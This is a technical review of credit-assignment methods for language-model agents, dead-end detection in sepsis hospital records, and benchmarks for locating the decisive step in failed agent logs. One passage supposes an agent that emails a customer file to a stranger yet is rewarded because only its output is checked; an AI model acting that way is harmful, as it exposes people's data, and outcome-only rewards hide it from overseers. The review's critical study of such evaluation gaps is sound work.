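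Value networks may be inaccurate in practice. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested them on mathematical reasoning tasks in the 2024 paper that introduced VinePPO, and found them barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Instead of using a value network, VinePPO estimates the value of a point in a solution by having the model finish the solution several times from there and counting how often the answer is right. It did better than PPO with a value network on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH.

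Every such estimate requires extra runs. Restoring an agent's environment is difficult, and Zhang notes that feeding the earlier text back into a model may not restore its exact internal state. Researchers should therefore repeat supposedly identical branches to see how much the results vary without any deliberate change.

Later results with value networks are mixed. PPO with a learned critic was compared with GRPO on two common benchmarks, ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, PPO's success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on both. With a 1.5B model, PPO's success rate was 18 points lower on ALFWorld and 5 points lower on WebShop. These figures don't show whether the larger critic ranked individual turns better than the smaller one.

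A process reward model scores each step of a solution or task. One early example, Math-Shepherd, labels a step as good if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. In the address example, every turn from the second onwards would get a bad label, and turn 1 probably would too, since only 5% of continuations from it succeed. An investigator would have to look for the small drop in success rate between turns. AgentPRM adapts the idea to agents by training the scorer with temporal-difference learning, which avoids rerunning the environment. AgentPRM reports that this is eight times as sample-efficient as labelling by continuation.

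How a program combines the scores also matters. If nine sound turns score +1 each and the ruinous turn scores −1, the sum is +8, which looks like a good run. PURE, another method that Zhang reviews, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so good turns can't offset a bad one.

SPA-RL applies return decomposition to agents, using a small network to predict how far the task has progressed after each turn. Like RUDDER's network, it could predict every final outcome correctly and still attribute a failure to the wrong turn.

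*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an early action directly. Its method samples several openings of a task, runs several continuations from the end of each, and compares the openings' completion rates. If the openings in the address example are three turns long, those that overwrite the file get −0.125 and the one that saves a copy gets +0.875. The method judges later turns only against other continuations from the same point. Once the file is overwritten, all of those continuations fail, so the later turns get no blame.

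The method finds the mistake to within three turns, because all the turns in an opening share its credit. It doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, except that at least one sampled opening has to avoid the mistake. It also needs a successful reference run for each training task and an environment where new runs can start from a chosen point.

GiGPO, published in 2025, gets some of the same information without a critic or extra runs. It groups turns, taken from different runs, where the agent saw the same observation, and compares the returns that followed. In the address example, the agent sees the same screen at turn 2 in all eight runs, so overwriting the file gets −0.38. If later screens show that the old addresses are gone, the method compares the failed runs' later turns only with one another, and those turns get zero. If later screens look the same in every run, the method compares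 failed runs with successful ones, and the failed runs' later turns also get −0.38.

### Asking the model which turns mattered

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapt the original hindsight method to language models. Their method, HCAPO, doesn't train a separate hindsight model. It adds the successful outcome to the language model's prompt and computes how probable each of the agent's actions then is. If $h_t$ is this probability for turn $t$, averaged over the tokens of the action, and $\bar h$ is the mean of $h_t$ over the run, the turn's value is

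$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\bar h}$$

HCAPO keeps $\rho_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, compares $Q_t$ across the group of runs, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

The original hindsight ratio divides by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known, while HCAPO divides by the average score of the other actions in the run. An action that is easy to predict whatever the outcome, such as pressing the only available button, would have an original ratio of 1 and get no credit. HCAPO can give the same action above-average credit just because it is predictable.

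The method also can't single out a mistake in a failed run. A failed run gets a reward of 0, so $Q_t$ is 0 at every turn, regardless of the hindsight scores. In the address example, HCAPO could learn about turn 2 only from successful runs, by giving extra credit to saving a copy. Even then, it may undervalue early preparation. Tan and colleagues found that the model readily identified final actions, such as cleaning an object, as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the earlier actions that made them possible, such as going to the right place. Their optional remedy averages each turn's value with the next turn's, which moves credit back by only one turn.

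HCAPO still trained much better agents than GRPO did. With the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, the success rate was 66.1% with GRPO and 73.8% with HCAPO on WebShop. On ALFWorld, it was 77.6% with GRPO and 91.4% with HCAPO, or 96.9% with the averaging. Results with the 1.5B version improved steadily as the hindsight term got more weight, which is good evidence that the term helped. But GiGPO did nearly as well as basic HCAPO with the 7B model, reaching 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld, so most of the gain is possible without hindsight.

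Tan and colleagues cite a decline in "redundant" actions during training as evidence that the scores identify useless actions. But they define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is low, and the training rewarded high scores. Chen and colleagues warn about this problem, where the signals used to train and evaluate an agent share the same assumptions. More independent evidence is that WebShop runs took about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

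*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's own judgment, but checks it against other runs. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the agent periodically summarizes its work. In Self-Credit, it also cites the turns that produced important evidence. The training program then looks for matching turns in the other runs of the group. A cited turn in a successful run gets extra credit if no failed run cites a match, and still more if at least two successful runs do. A cited turn in a failed run gets extra blame if at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite a match. All other turns keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

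These rules can catch a confident mistake because they don't depend on how probable the action was. In a search task, the agent is likely to cite a misleading document that it trusts. In the address example, though, the agent may regard overwriting the file as routine and never cite it, and then turn 2 gets the same blame as the other turns. A harmless turn can also get extra blame if two failed runs happen to cite it and no successful run does.

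The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches. Accuracy on 83 test questions, averaged over three seeds, was as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Best other method | 32.1% | 41.4% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Self-Credit without extra blame for repeated failures | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 32.5% | 38.6% |

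The extra blame for particular turns in failed runs may matter mainly because it offsets the extra credit. Removing only this blame (fourth row) did more damage than removing all the comparisons between runs, which gave accuracies of 28.9% and 41.0%. Without the blame, the 8B agent learned to search excessively and never commit to an answer.

Yin and colleagues also compared the cited turns with the turns in which a search found a document needed for the answer. On a scale that penalizes both missed turns and false citations, where 100 is perfect, the 32B agent scored 59.7, compared with 43.1 for citing every turn and 32.8 for citing at random. This score is better evidence about credit than a success rate, but it concerns turns that helped, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent can recognize a turn that caused a run to fail.

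### Using uncertainty as a guide

Other methods focus training on the actions where the model was uncertain, on the theory that those are where it made a real choice. CARL, for example, updates only the agent's most uncertain actions. In its developers' tests, it matched full training with 72% fewer updates, but because it skips the other actions, it could leave a confident mistake uncorrected.

*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to eligibility traces. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer. The paper's method, S-trace, passes part of each token's update back to earlier tokens, with a decay of 0.9 per token. Only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain receive these extra updates.

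GRPO applies an answer's credit or blame to every token in it, so blame reaches early tokens despite the decay. Each selected token also collects decayed updates from all the tokens that follow it. These add up to about 9 times an ordinary update (0.9 + 0.81 + ...), so a selected token gets about 10 times as much credit or blame as an unselected one, unless it is near the end. If a confident mistake is among the unselected 80% of tokens, its share of the total blame is about 36% of what it would be under GRPO.

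S-trace improved on GRPO by 1.80 percentage points with Qwen3-1.7B and 6.17 points with Qwen3-4B, averaged over five sets of maths problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right. With the 4B model, S-trace scored 64.66% when it selected uncertain tokens and 61.06% when it selected tokens at random. Random selection would still have beaten GRPO by about 2.6 points, which suggests that part of the gain does not come from finding the important tokens. With Qwen3-8B, S-trace had the best average on three harder sets, but GRPO was 11 points better on one of them. All of these tests involved single written answers, not agents that act over several turns.

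*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty more cautiously. Its method, GACA, mixes two advantages for each turn, GRPO's for the whole run and GiGPO's for the step:

$$A_t = (1-w_t)\,A^{\text{run}} + w_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's text was at that turn compared with its average for the run. An average turn has $c_t = 1$, so the step-level comparison makes up three quarters of the turn's advantage. When the agent is very confident, the share falls to about half, but never below half.

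GACA would still find the mistake in the address example if later screens show the loss. Both advantages are −0.38 at turn 2, so their mixture is −0.38 however confident the agent was. For an average later turn, the step-level advantage is zero and the mixture is only −0.09. GiGPO's comparison locates the mistake, and the agent's uncertainty affects how much blame the other turns receive. Confidence would matter more if the two advantages differed at the mistake itself.

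On ALFWorld with a 1.5B model, GACA reached a success rate of 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the uncertainty scores among the turns of each run lowered success to 88.5%. The shuffled version used the same set of weights, so it matters which turns get which weight.

It is still unclear whether uncertain turns are the ones responsible for the outcome. To examine the scores, the experimenters took pairs of turns from 32 runs and had the agent choose again 32 times at each turn. Two choices made at the same turn differed 17.9% of the time at the more uncertain turn in a pair and 10.4% of the time at the other. This confirms that the agent's choices vary more at uncertain turns, but the experimenters didn't measure how much those choices changed the outcome. For example, an agent that overwrites a file 95% of the time would show little variation at that turn,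 even if overwriting the file ruins the task.

### What the gains measure

Several of these methods used the same benchmarks and models, with these success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a learned critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
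| HCAPO, without averaging | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The table isn't a fair ranking. The papers behind the last three rows copied their GRPO results from earlier work instead of rerunning GRPO. The training lengths also differ. HCAPO's agents trained for 150 rounds, while GACA's 1.5B agent trained for 300 on ALFWorld. The table gives the GACA agent's best score from regular checks during training, but after 150 rounds it scored 92.2%. GACA's ALFWorld results also come from one training run per model, which is a common weakness. Of 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only 10 reported repeated training runs.

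The tasks are short, too. Zhang found that researchers had tested methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, whereas software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Self-Credit's agents averaged 38 or 39 turns, which is above the tested range but below 50. A mistake can stay hidden for longer in a longer run. In WebShop, by contrast, an agent that opens the wrong product can usually go back at any point before it buys.

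A higher success rate is weak evidence that a method assigns blame correctly, for the same reasons as in the smaller experiments. A failure also doesn't prove that the agent decided badly. In a survey, Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from cases where the agent lacked information it couldn't get, and from sensible attempts to gather information. Most of the surveyed methods don't separate these cases, so they may blame an agent for a choice that was reasonable at the time.

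Most of these tests also measure failure to reach a goal, not harm. In the HCAPO experiments on ALFWorld and WebShop, a run received 10 points for success and 0 for failure, with 0.1 deducted for an invalid action. A run that accomplished nothing would get the same 0 as a failed run that destroyed something. If the agent caused harm and still completed the task, the reward for success would reinforce the harmful action too. Suppose the address agent saved a copy, produced a correct list, and also emailed the customer file to a stranger at turn 2. If the program checked only the list, it would count the run as a success, and GRPO would make the agent more likely to send the email again.

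## Hospital records of treatments and deaths

Hospital records document real decisions and real harms. Much of the research concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and either can do harm. According to MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, too much fluid in the early hours of severe sepsis can increase the risk of death. Doctors may change the doses many times over several days, but a learning program often receives only one outcome per patient, survival or death.

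In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues look for treatments to avoid rather than the best one. Finding the best treatment requires knowing what every alternative would have done, including those doctors rarely tried. Even without that information, the records may contain enough deaths to show that a particular treatment is dangerous.

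### Dead ends and two critics

A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A rescue state is one from which the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery. Most patients are in neither. Taylor Killian compares a medical dead end to a dead-end road, where a driver is in the dead end as soon as they make the wrong turn. Hospital records show when a patient died, but not when the patient entered the dead end.

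The method trains two critics without discounting. One receives −1 when a patient dies and the other +1 when a patient recovers, and all other rewards are zero. Both assume the best possible treatment from the next step on, whereas most of the critics described earlier predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour. If the critic for deaths is correct, its value $Q_D$ for giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

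$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads immediately to a dead end, and $F_D$ is the probability that the patient dies at the next step. $M_D$ is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best treatment. The sum is the lowest achievable risk of death after this treatment, and in a dead end it is 1 for every treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues then set a condition on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

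$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - \lambda$$

For example, if a treatment has an 80% chance of causing a dead end or immediate death, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. The records don't show $P_D$ or $F_D$, but a policy meets the condition if it keeps $\pi(a \mid s)$ at or below $1 + Q_D(s,a)$. Since $M_D$ cannot be negative, $-Q_D$ is at least $P_D + F_D$, and therefore at least $\lambda$, so $1 + Q_D$ is at most $1 - \lambda$.

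This condition is a weak restriction. In the inspection example, skipping has a value of −0.2, so the agent could skip 80% of its inspections and still meet the condition. In a dead end, the condition rules out every treatment, so no policy can meet it.

If every patient either dies or recovers, a correct critic for recoveries would always output $1 + Q_D$, so it would add no information. Fatemi and colleagues use this second critic to check for errors, and raise a flag only when both critics indicate danger.

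Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* claims that the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard methods. The paper's argument covers critics that store a separate value for every state and treatment, all starting at −1, so every untried treatment counts as a dead end. The hospital study used neural networks instead, so the claim does not directly apply to it.

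### Blaming the last way out

Suppose again that a crack appears at step 60 in every plant that is going to explode. The dead end begins with the crack, although nothing the agent did at step 60 caused it. Someone can still find the early cause by using the critic for deaths to compare the two choices at step 0, where the lowest achievable risk is 0.2 after skipping the inspection and 0.02 after inspecting.

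The result changes if the agent gets a second chance, such as the emergency repair at step 50 that cuts the risk back to 0.02. The critic assumes that the agent will make the repair, so it predicts a risk of 0.02 after either choice at step 0 and assigns no blame to skipping the inspection. The predicted risk rises to 0.2 only when the agent fails to make the repair. This is true even if the agent has never made the repair, in which case skipping the inspection is what raised the risk in practice.

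The method therefore assigns blame to the step that makes death unavoidable, which may come well after the first mistake. This is useful in a warning system, because a doctor needs to know when the last chance to save a patient is approaching. It is less useful to an investigator, since an earlier error may be the only reason the patient needed saving.

Fatemi and colleagues checked the method on a small grid where they had placed the dead ends themselves. Once the agent enters the dead-end region, it drifts towards a "death gate" whatever it does. Apart from a few errors due to incomplete training, the critics identified the region correctly. This is good evidence that the critics can find a dead end when the agent is free to explore. Hospital records are a much harder test because doctors do not choose treatments at random.

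### How often the method raised flags

The hospital data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with presumed sepsis in Boston, of whom 1,881 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 44 measurements. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible treatments. A network with memory turned each patient's history into a state. The test group, which the networks had not trained on, contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

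A treatment got a red flag if the critics put its lowest achievable risk of death at 25% or more. A state got one if the median over all 25 treatments passed the same thresholds. These were the results at different times before the end of the record:

| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged, died | Treatments flagged, survived | States flagged, died | States flagged, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
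| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags clearly distinguish patients who died from those who survived, but the numbers of patients are small. The percentages imply 5 of 185 patients at 48 hours (2.7%) and 30 of 246 at 24 hours (12.2%). Because far more patients survived than died, up to a third of the treatments flagged at 24 hours went to survivors. Most patients who died had no flag even four hours before death.

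A red flag is also a much weaker condition than the theory's definition of a dead end. A state could get a red flag even if 12 of the 25 treatments carried a risk below 25%. Fatemi and colleagues used the median because the critics can be badly wrong about treatments that doctors rarely gave. They prove that some threshold separates true dead ends from other states, but it may be very close to −1. They chose −0.25 from histograms of the test patients, so the error rates may be lower than they would be on new patients.

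The 25% is also not a reliable probability. The training program oversampled the final steps of patients who died, which tends to raise the predicted risk. Fatemi and colleagues note that critics of this kind tend to be too optimistic, which lowers it.

Fatemi and colleagues describe the flagged treatments at 24 hours as detrimental, but a flag alone doesn't show this. In a true dead end, every treatment gets a flag although none makes any difference. Blaming a treatment requires comparing it with the alternatives. They did so and found that the treatments given looked worse than the best five of the 25. Some gap would appear even if all 25 were equally good, because the highest of many noisy estimates are usually too high. With independent errors of 5 percentage points, the treatment ranked fifth would look about 4.5 points better than average.

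### Earlier warnings from the worst cases

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) made the method more cautious in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic models predict the whole range of possible returns, and the method averages only the worst part, such as the worst 10%. They also added a training penalty that lowers the values of treatments missing from the data.

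In the inspection example, every run in the worst 10% after skipping ends in an explosion, so skipping gets a value of −1, as if the explosion were certain, while inspecting gets −0.2. Any risk of 10% or more looks like a dead end on this scale, which makes earlier warnings likely but also makes it harder to tell a dangerous state from a hopeless one.

The new data covered 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. It was divided into hourly steps and again included 25 treatments. The new version warned about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. However, its first flag came earlier by a similar amount for survivors and for patients who died, so the earlier warnings alone do not show that it was better at identifying dying patients.

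A more informative comparison covers all thresholds and measures how well the flags separate the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. Adding only the training penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77, so most of the gain doesn't require looking at the worst cases. The test is still based on who died and doesn't show which treatment was responsible.

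### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors give more fluid and higher doses of vasopressors to patients who are more likely to die. If the recorded state doesn't fully capture how ill a patient is, strong treatment will look dangerous.

Suppose that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are moderately ill and half severely ill. Strong treatment cuts the risk of death from 10% to 8% in the first group and from 50% to 40% in the second. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, and give strong treatment to 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The records then show these results:

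| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 184 | 36.8% |
| Standard | 500 | 70 | 14.0% |

Strong treatment saves lives in both groups, yet in these records it appears more than twice as deadly as standard treatment. With a threshold of 25%, correct critics trained on the records would red-flag strong treatment but not standard treatment. Training them on more records of the same kind would only increase their confidence in this result.

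This error can also affect programs that recommend treatments. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that states that mix sicker and healthier patients bias the learned policy against high doses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives an example of the opposite bias, in which a program that predicts deaths among pneumonia patients can learn that asthma lowers the risk because patients with asthma are more likely to get intensive care.

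Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the dead-end method to 7,792 patients with septic shock in *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*. 24 hours before the end, the method flagged 8.3% of treatments given to patients who died and 0.7% of those given to survivors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that patients who died had received higher doses because of their complex conditions. But when one patient was given a high dose of vasopressor to keep blood pressure from collapsing, then deteriorated and was flagged, they took this as a sign that the method works. The record would look the same if the drug was harmless and the patient was already deteriorating.

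Fatemi and colleagues reply to the objection that the patients who died were different from the start. They aligned the records of 74 patients who died and 77 who survived at each patient's first red or yellow flag, where yellow means a risk of at least 15%. Before the flag, the two groups had very similar estimated risks and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. The groups diverged afterwards, which Fatemi and colleagues take as evidence against an inherent difference and as a sign that treatment may have mattered.

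This reply is only partly convincing. Groups with similar average measurements may still differ in ways nobody recorded, and the patients' estimated risks were similar by design because they were all chosen just after crossing the same threshold. The estimates also began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply. The treatment may have caused the decline, or doctors may have been responding to it. The rise in doses suggests that many doctors had already noticed the deterioration, although Killian told MIT News that the model detected it almost eight hours before doctors did.

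Averaging the data over four hours makes it harder to tell which event came first. Researchers have begun to study such timing problems directly, and *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two papers from 2026 that do so.

### Facts missing from the records

A more detailed state reduces the problem. Fatemi and colleagues included each patient's history, and *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates three severity scores at every step for a similar group of patients. But those scores come from recorded measurements, so they can't supply a fact that only the doctor knew. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, which leaves much about them unobserved.

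Researchers can use simulated patients to test the effect of missing information, because they can hide a fact from the program and still know the right answer. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes one such experiment, in which hiding patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes made a learned policy look better than it was. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) used a similar simulation in which hidden diabetes affected only the response to vasopressors. Its measure of the uncertainty due to hidden factors was correctly highest for vasopressors, and did not shrink with more data.

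Researchers cannot rerun a real patient's case, and the records may not show what continued treatment would have done. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient's last record as the death, even if the patient died hours or days later, and they include patients who asked to stop treatment or whose life support was disconnected. They present three patients in detail, and the notes for all three mention a possible or planned switch to comfort care alone. They regard such notes as confirming that dead ends exist. But if doctors and families usually stop treatment when a patient looks hopeless, the records will show nearly all such patients dying, including any whom further treatment would have saved.

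Some of the causal claims are stronger than the evidence allows. Killian told MIT News that better alternatives might have avoided more than 11% of suboptimal treatments, although the same article lists estimating causal relationships as future work. The 2023 paper explicitly makes no causal claims about treatments. In an appendix, Fatemi and colleagues tell reviewers how their method differs from earlier work, but don't address confounding. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to judge the treatments it flagged.

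The choice of which deaths to count also matters. Both dead-end studies count only deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, so a patient whom a treatment killed a week later would be recorded as a survivor. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, defend a similar limit, arguing that penalizing an agent for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that stabilizing and discharging patients is a mistake. But *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) found that policies trained only to reduce pain chose actions associated with more deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Counting deaths only until discharge would miss these later deaths, but counting every later death would include some unrelated to the treatment.

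## Failure logs in which people marked the decisive step

A language-model agent leaves a log of the messages it wrote and the tools it used. When a run fails, a person can read the log and mark the step that decided the failure. Researchers then give the same log to an automatic judge, usually another language model, and measure how often it picks the marked step. This score tests blame assignment directly, unlike a success rate.

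A learned critic can be tested the same way. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives each step a learned reward and identifies the mistake as the step where the running total of rewards falls most steeply. If the critic's predictions were perfect, this rule would find the address agent's mistake, but in the inspection example it would pick the explosion (−80) instead of the skipped inspection (−9).

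### The Who&When dataset

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer a question. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the logs, each of which has at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps each.

A mistake is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after correcting agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The label for a failed run is then

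$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0} t$$

However, nobody reran the corrected runs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators worked by reading the logs. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked one agent and one step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their marks, and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. Since only one expert marked each log at first, we don't know how often two would have independently chosen the same step.

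Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy (%) when the judge did not know the correct answer to the team's question, and the second is the accuracy when it did:

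| Procedure | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 / 54.3 | 53.4 / 55.2 | 13.5 / 12.5 | 3.5 / 5.3 |
| Step by step | 26.0 / 35.2 | 32.8 / 34.5 | 15.3 / 25.5 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Binary search | 30.1 / 44.1 | 36.2 / 51.7 | 16.6 / 24.0 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Without the answer, all three procedures were worse than chance at naming the step in the short logs. Knowing the answer always helped with naming the agent. For naming the step, it helped in three comparisons, hurt in two and made no difference in one, although the paper states that it always helped. Each difference for the hand-built team was a single log, but on the short logs the answer clearly helped the judges that read step by step or by halves.

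### Higher scores in 2026

These scores are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same procedures with three newer models. Using binary search, these models found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of all 184 logs, compared with about 16% for GPT-4o averaged over both settings. Better models therefore account for part of the progress.

Their own method, DeFA, found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of logs and the responsible agent in 68.5% to 72.3%. These scores are among the highest published in 2026. DeFA first builds a graph showing which steps used the instructions or results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and has a model choose the decisive one. In one log, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the team gives the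 wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the decisive one, because the table from step 12 was right.

The links between errors seem to improve accuracy. When Deng and colleagues ran the final stage without these links, but with the same candidate steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The full method included the marked step among its candidates in 83.2% of logs, so in about 30% of logs the marked step was a candidate but the method selected another.

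DeFA's gain is mostly in locating the step more precisely. Judges that read the whole log at once came within three steps of the marked step in 61% to 73% of logs, compared with 69% to 72% for DeFA. Three steps is a wide margin in a ten-step log, but it may be enough for someone who plans to read that part of the log anyway.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, get the links from inside a language model instead of asking it to describe them. Their method, SOAP, gives each step a score $S(s_i)$ for how much it looks like an error. It then adds a share of the scores of later steps:

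$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1, not a discount factor, and $B_i$ is a weighted average of the later scores. The weights reflect how strongly the model attends to step $i$ when it processes each later step. An eligibility trace also passes errors back to earlier steps, but it weights them by recency.

Using a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the marked step in 47.6% of logs from the generated teams and 34.5% of logs from the hand-built team. The second figure is based on test sets of only 29 logs. SOAP learns from unmarked failed runs, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some marked logs to choose its settings.

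Another approach is to train a judge on errors whose position is known. AgenTracer inserted errors into runs and replayed failed runs with corrections. Its 8-billion-parameter judge beat larger general models on Who&When. But when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder, another judge trained on inserted errors, it found only 15.9% of the marked steps in one part of Who&When and 13.3% in the other. A judge trained on inserted errors therefore doesn't reliably find natural ones.

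Tests that use inserted errors are also easier. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such logs, with an average of 7.5 steps. DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3% of a sample of 300, and even judges that read the whole log at once found it in about 70%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent logs because scores on them are near the maximum. It is unclear how much of this is because the logs are short and how much is because inserted errors are easier to notice.

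### Replaying a run from the corrected step

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) checks a diagnosis without human labels. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle recalls and record damaged stock. A judge reads a failed run and chooses one step and an action to replace it. Five times, the program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the same agent continue. It also replays the agent's original action five times from the same state, as a placebo. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo, in percentage points. If four of the five corrected runs succeed and one of the five placebo runs does, the diagnosis scores 60.

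The inspection example shows why the placebo matters. Suppose the agent skipped the inspection, the plant exploded, and a judge blames the last routine step. If the program replaces that step with an equivalent one, the plant still survives four replays in five, because the explosion is random in each replay. This useless correction would score 80% without a placebo but zero on average with one, while replacing the skipped inspection would score 98 − 80 = 18 points, the true difference in risk. But with only five replays of each kind, that score has a standard error of about 19 points. Canale and Soulis reduce this problem by keeping only failures that recur in at least 80% of replays, a rule that would exclude the plant explosion.

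The test covered 13 models and 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Replaying the agent's own action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the placebo a poor diagnosis would often have looked right. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to correct the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. By then, a single action often could not save the task.

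A successful replay shows that a correction works, but not that it fixed the early cause. Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can make the run succeed, and Canale and Soulis accept either answer.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that has the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcome changes, so it doesn't need a corrected action. Blame then depends on how the agent usually acts, as the advantage does. The address agent overwrites its file 95% of the time, so a new choice at turn 2 raises the success rate only from 0 to 5%. A new choice at turn 1 has the same effect, because the rerun also includes a new turn 2. The method has a rule to deal with this confusion, but its developer had tested it only on synthetic cases.

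Replay can also show that a failure has no point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents for a change to the database that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of them (11.1%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up. On three of their five sets of logs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

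This doesn't mean that 89% of failures have no decisive error in Who&When's sense, since an agent that gave up might have succeeded by continuing. The share of failures with a point of no return also ranged from 0% to 87% across agents and tasks. On Who&When, always blaming the last step is correct for only 12% of the hand-built team's logs.

### Late guesses and long logs

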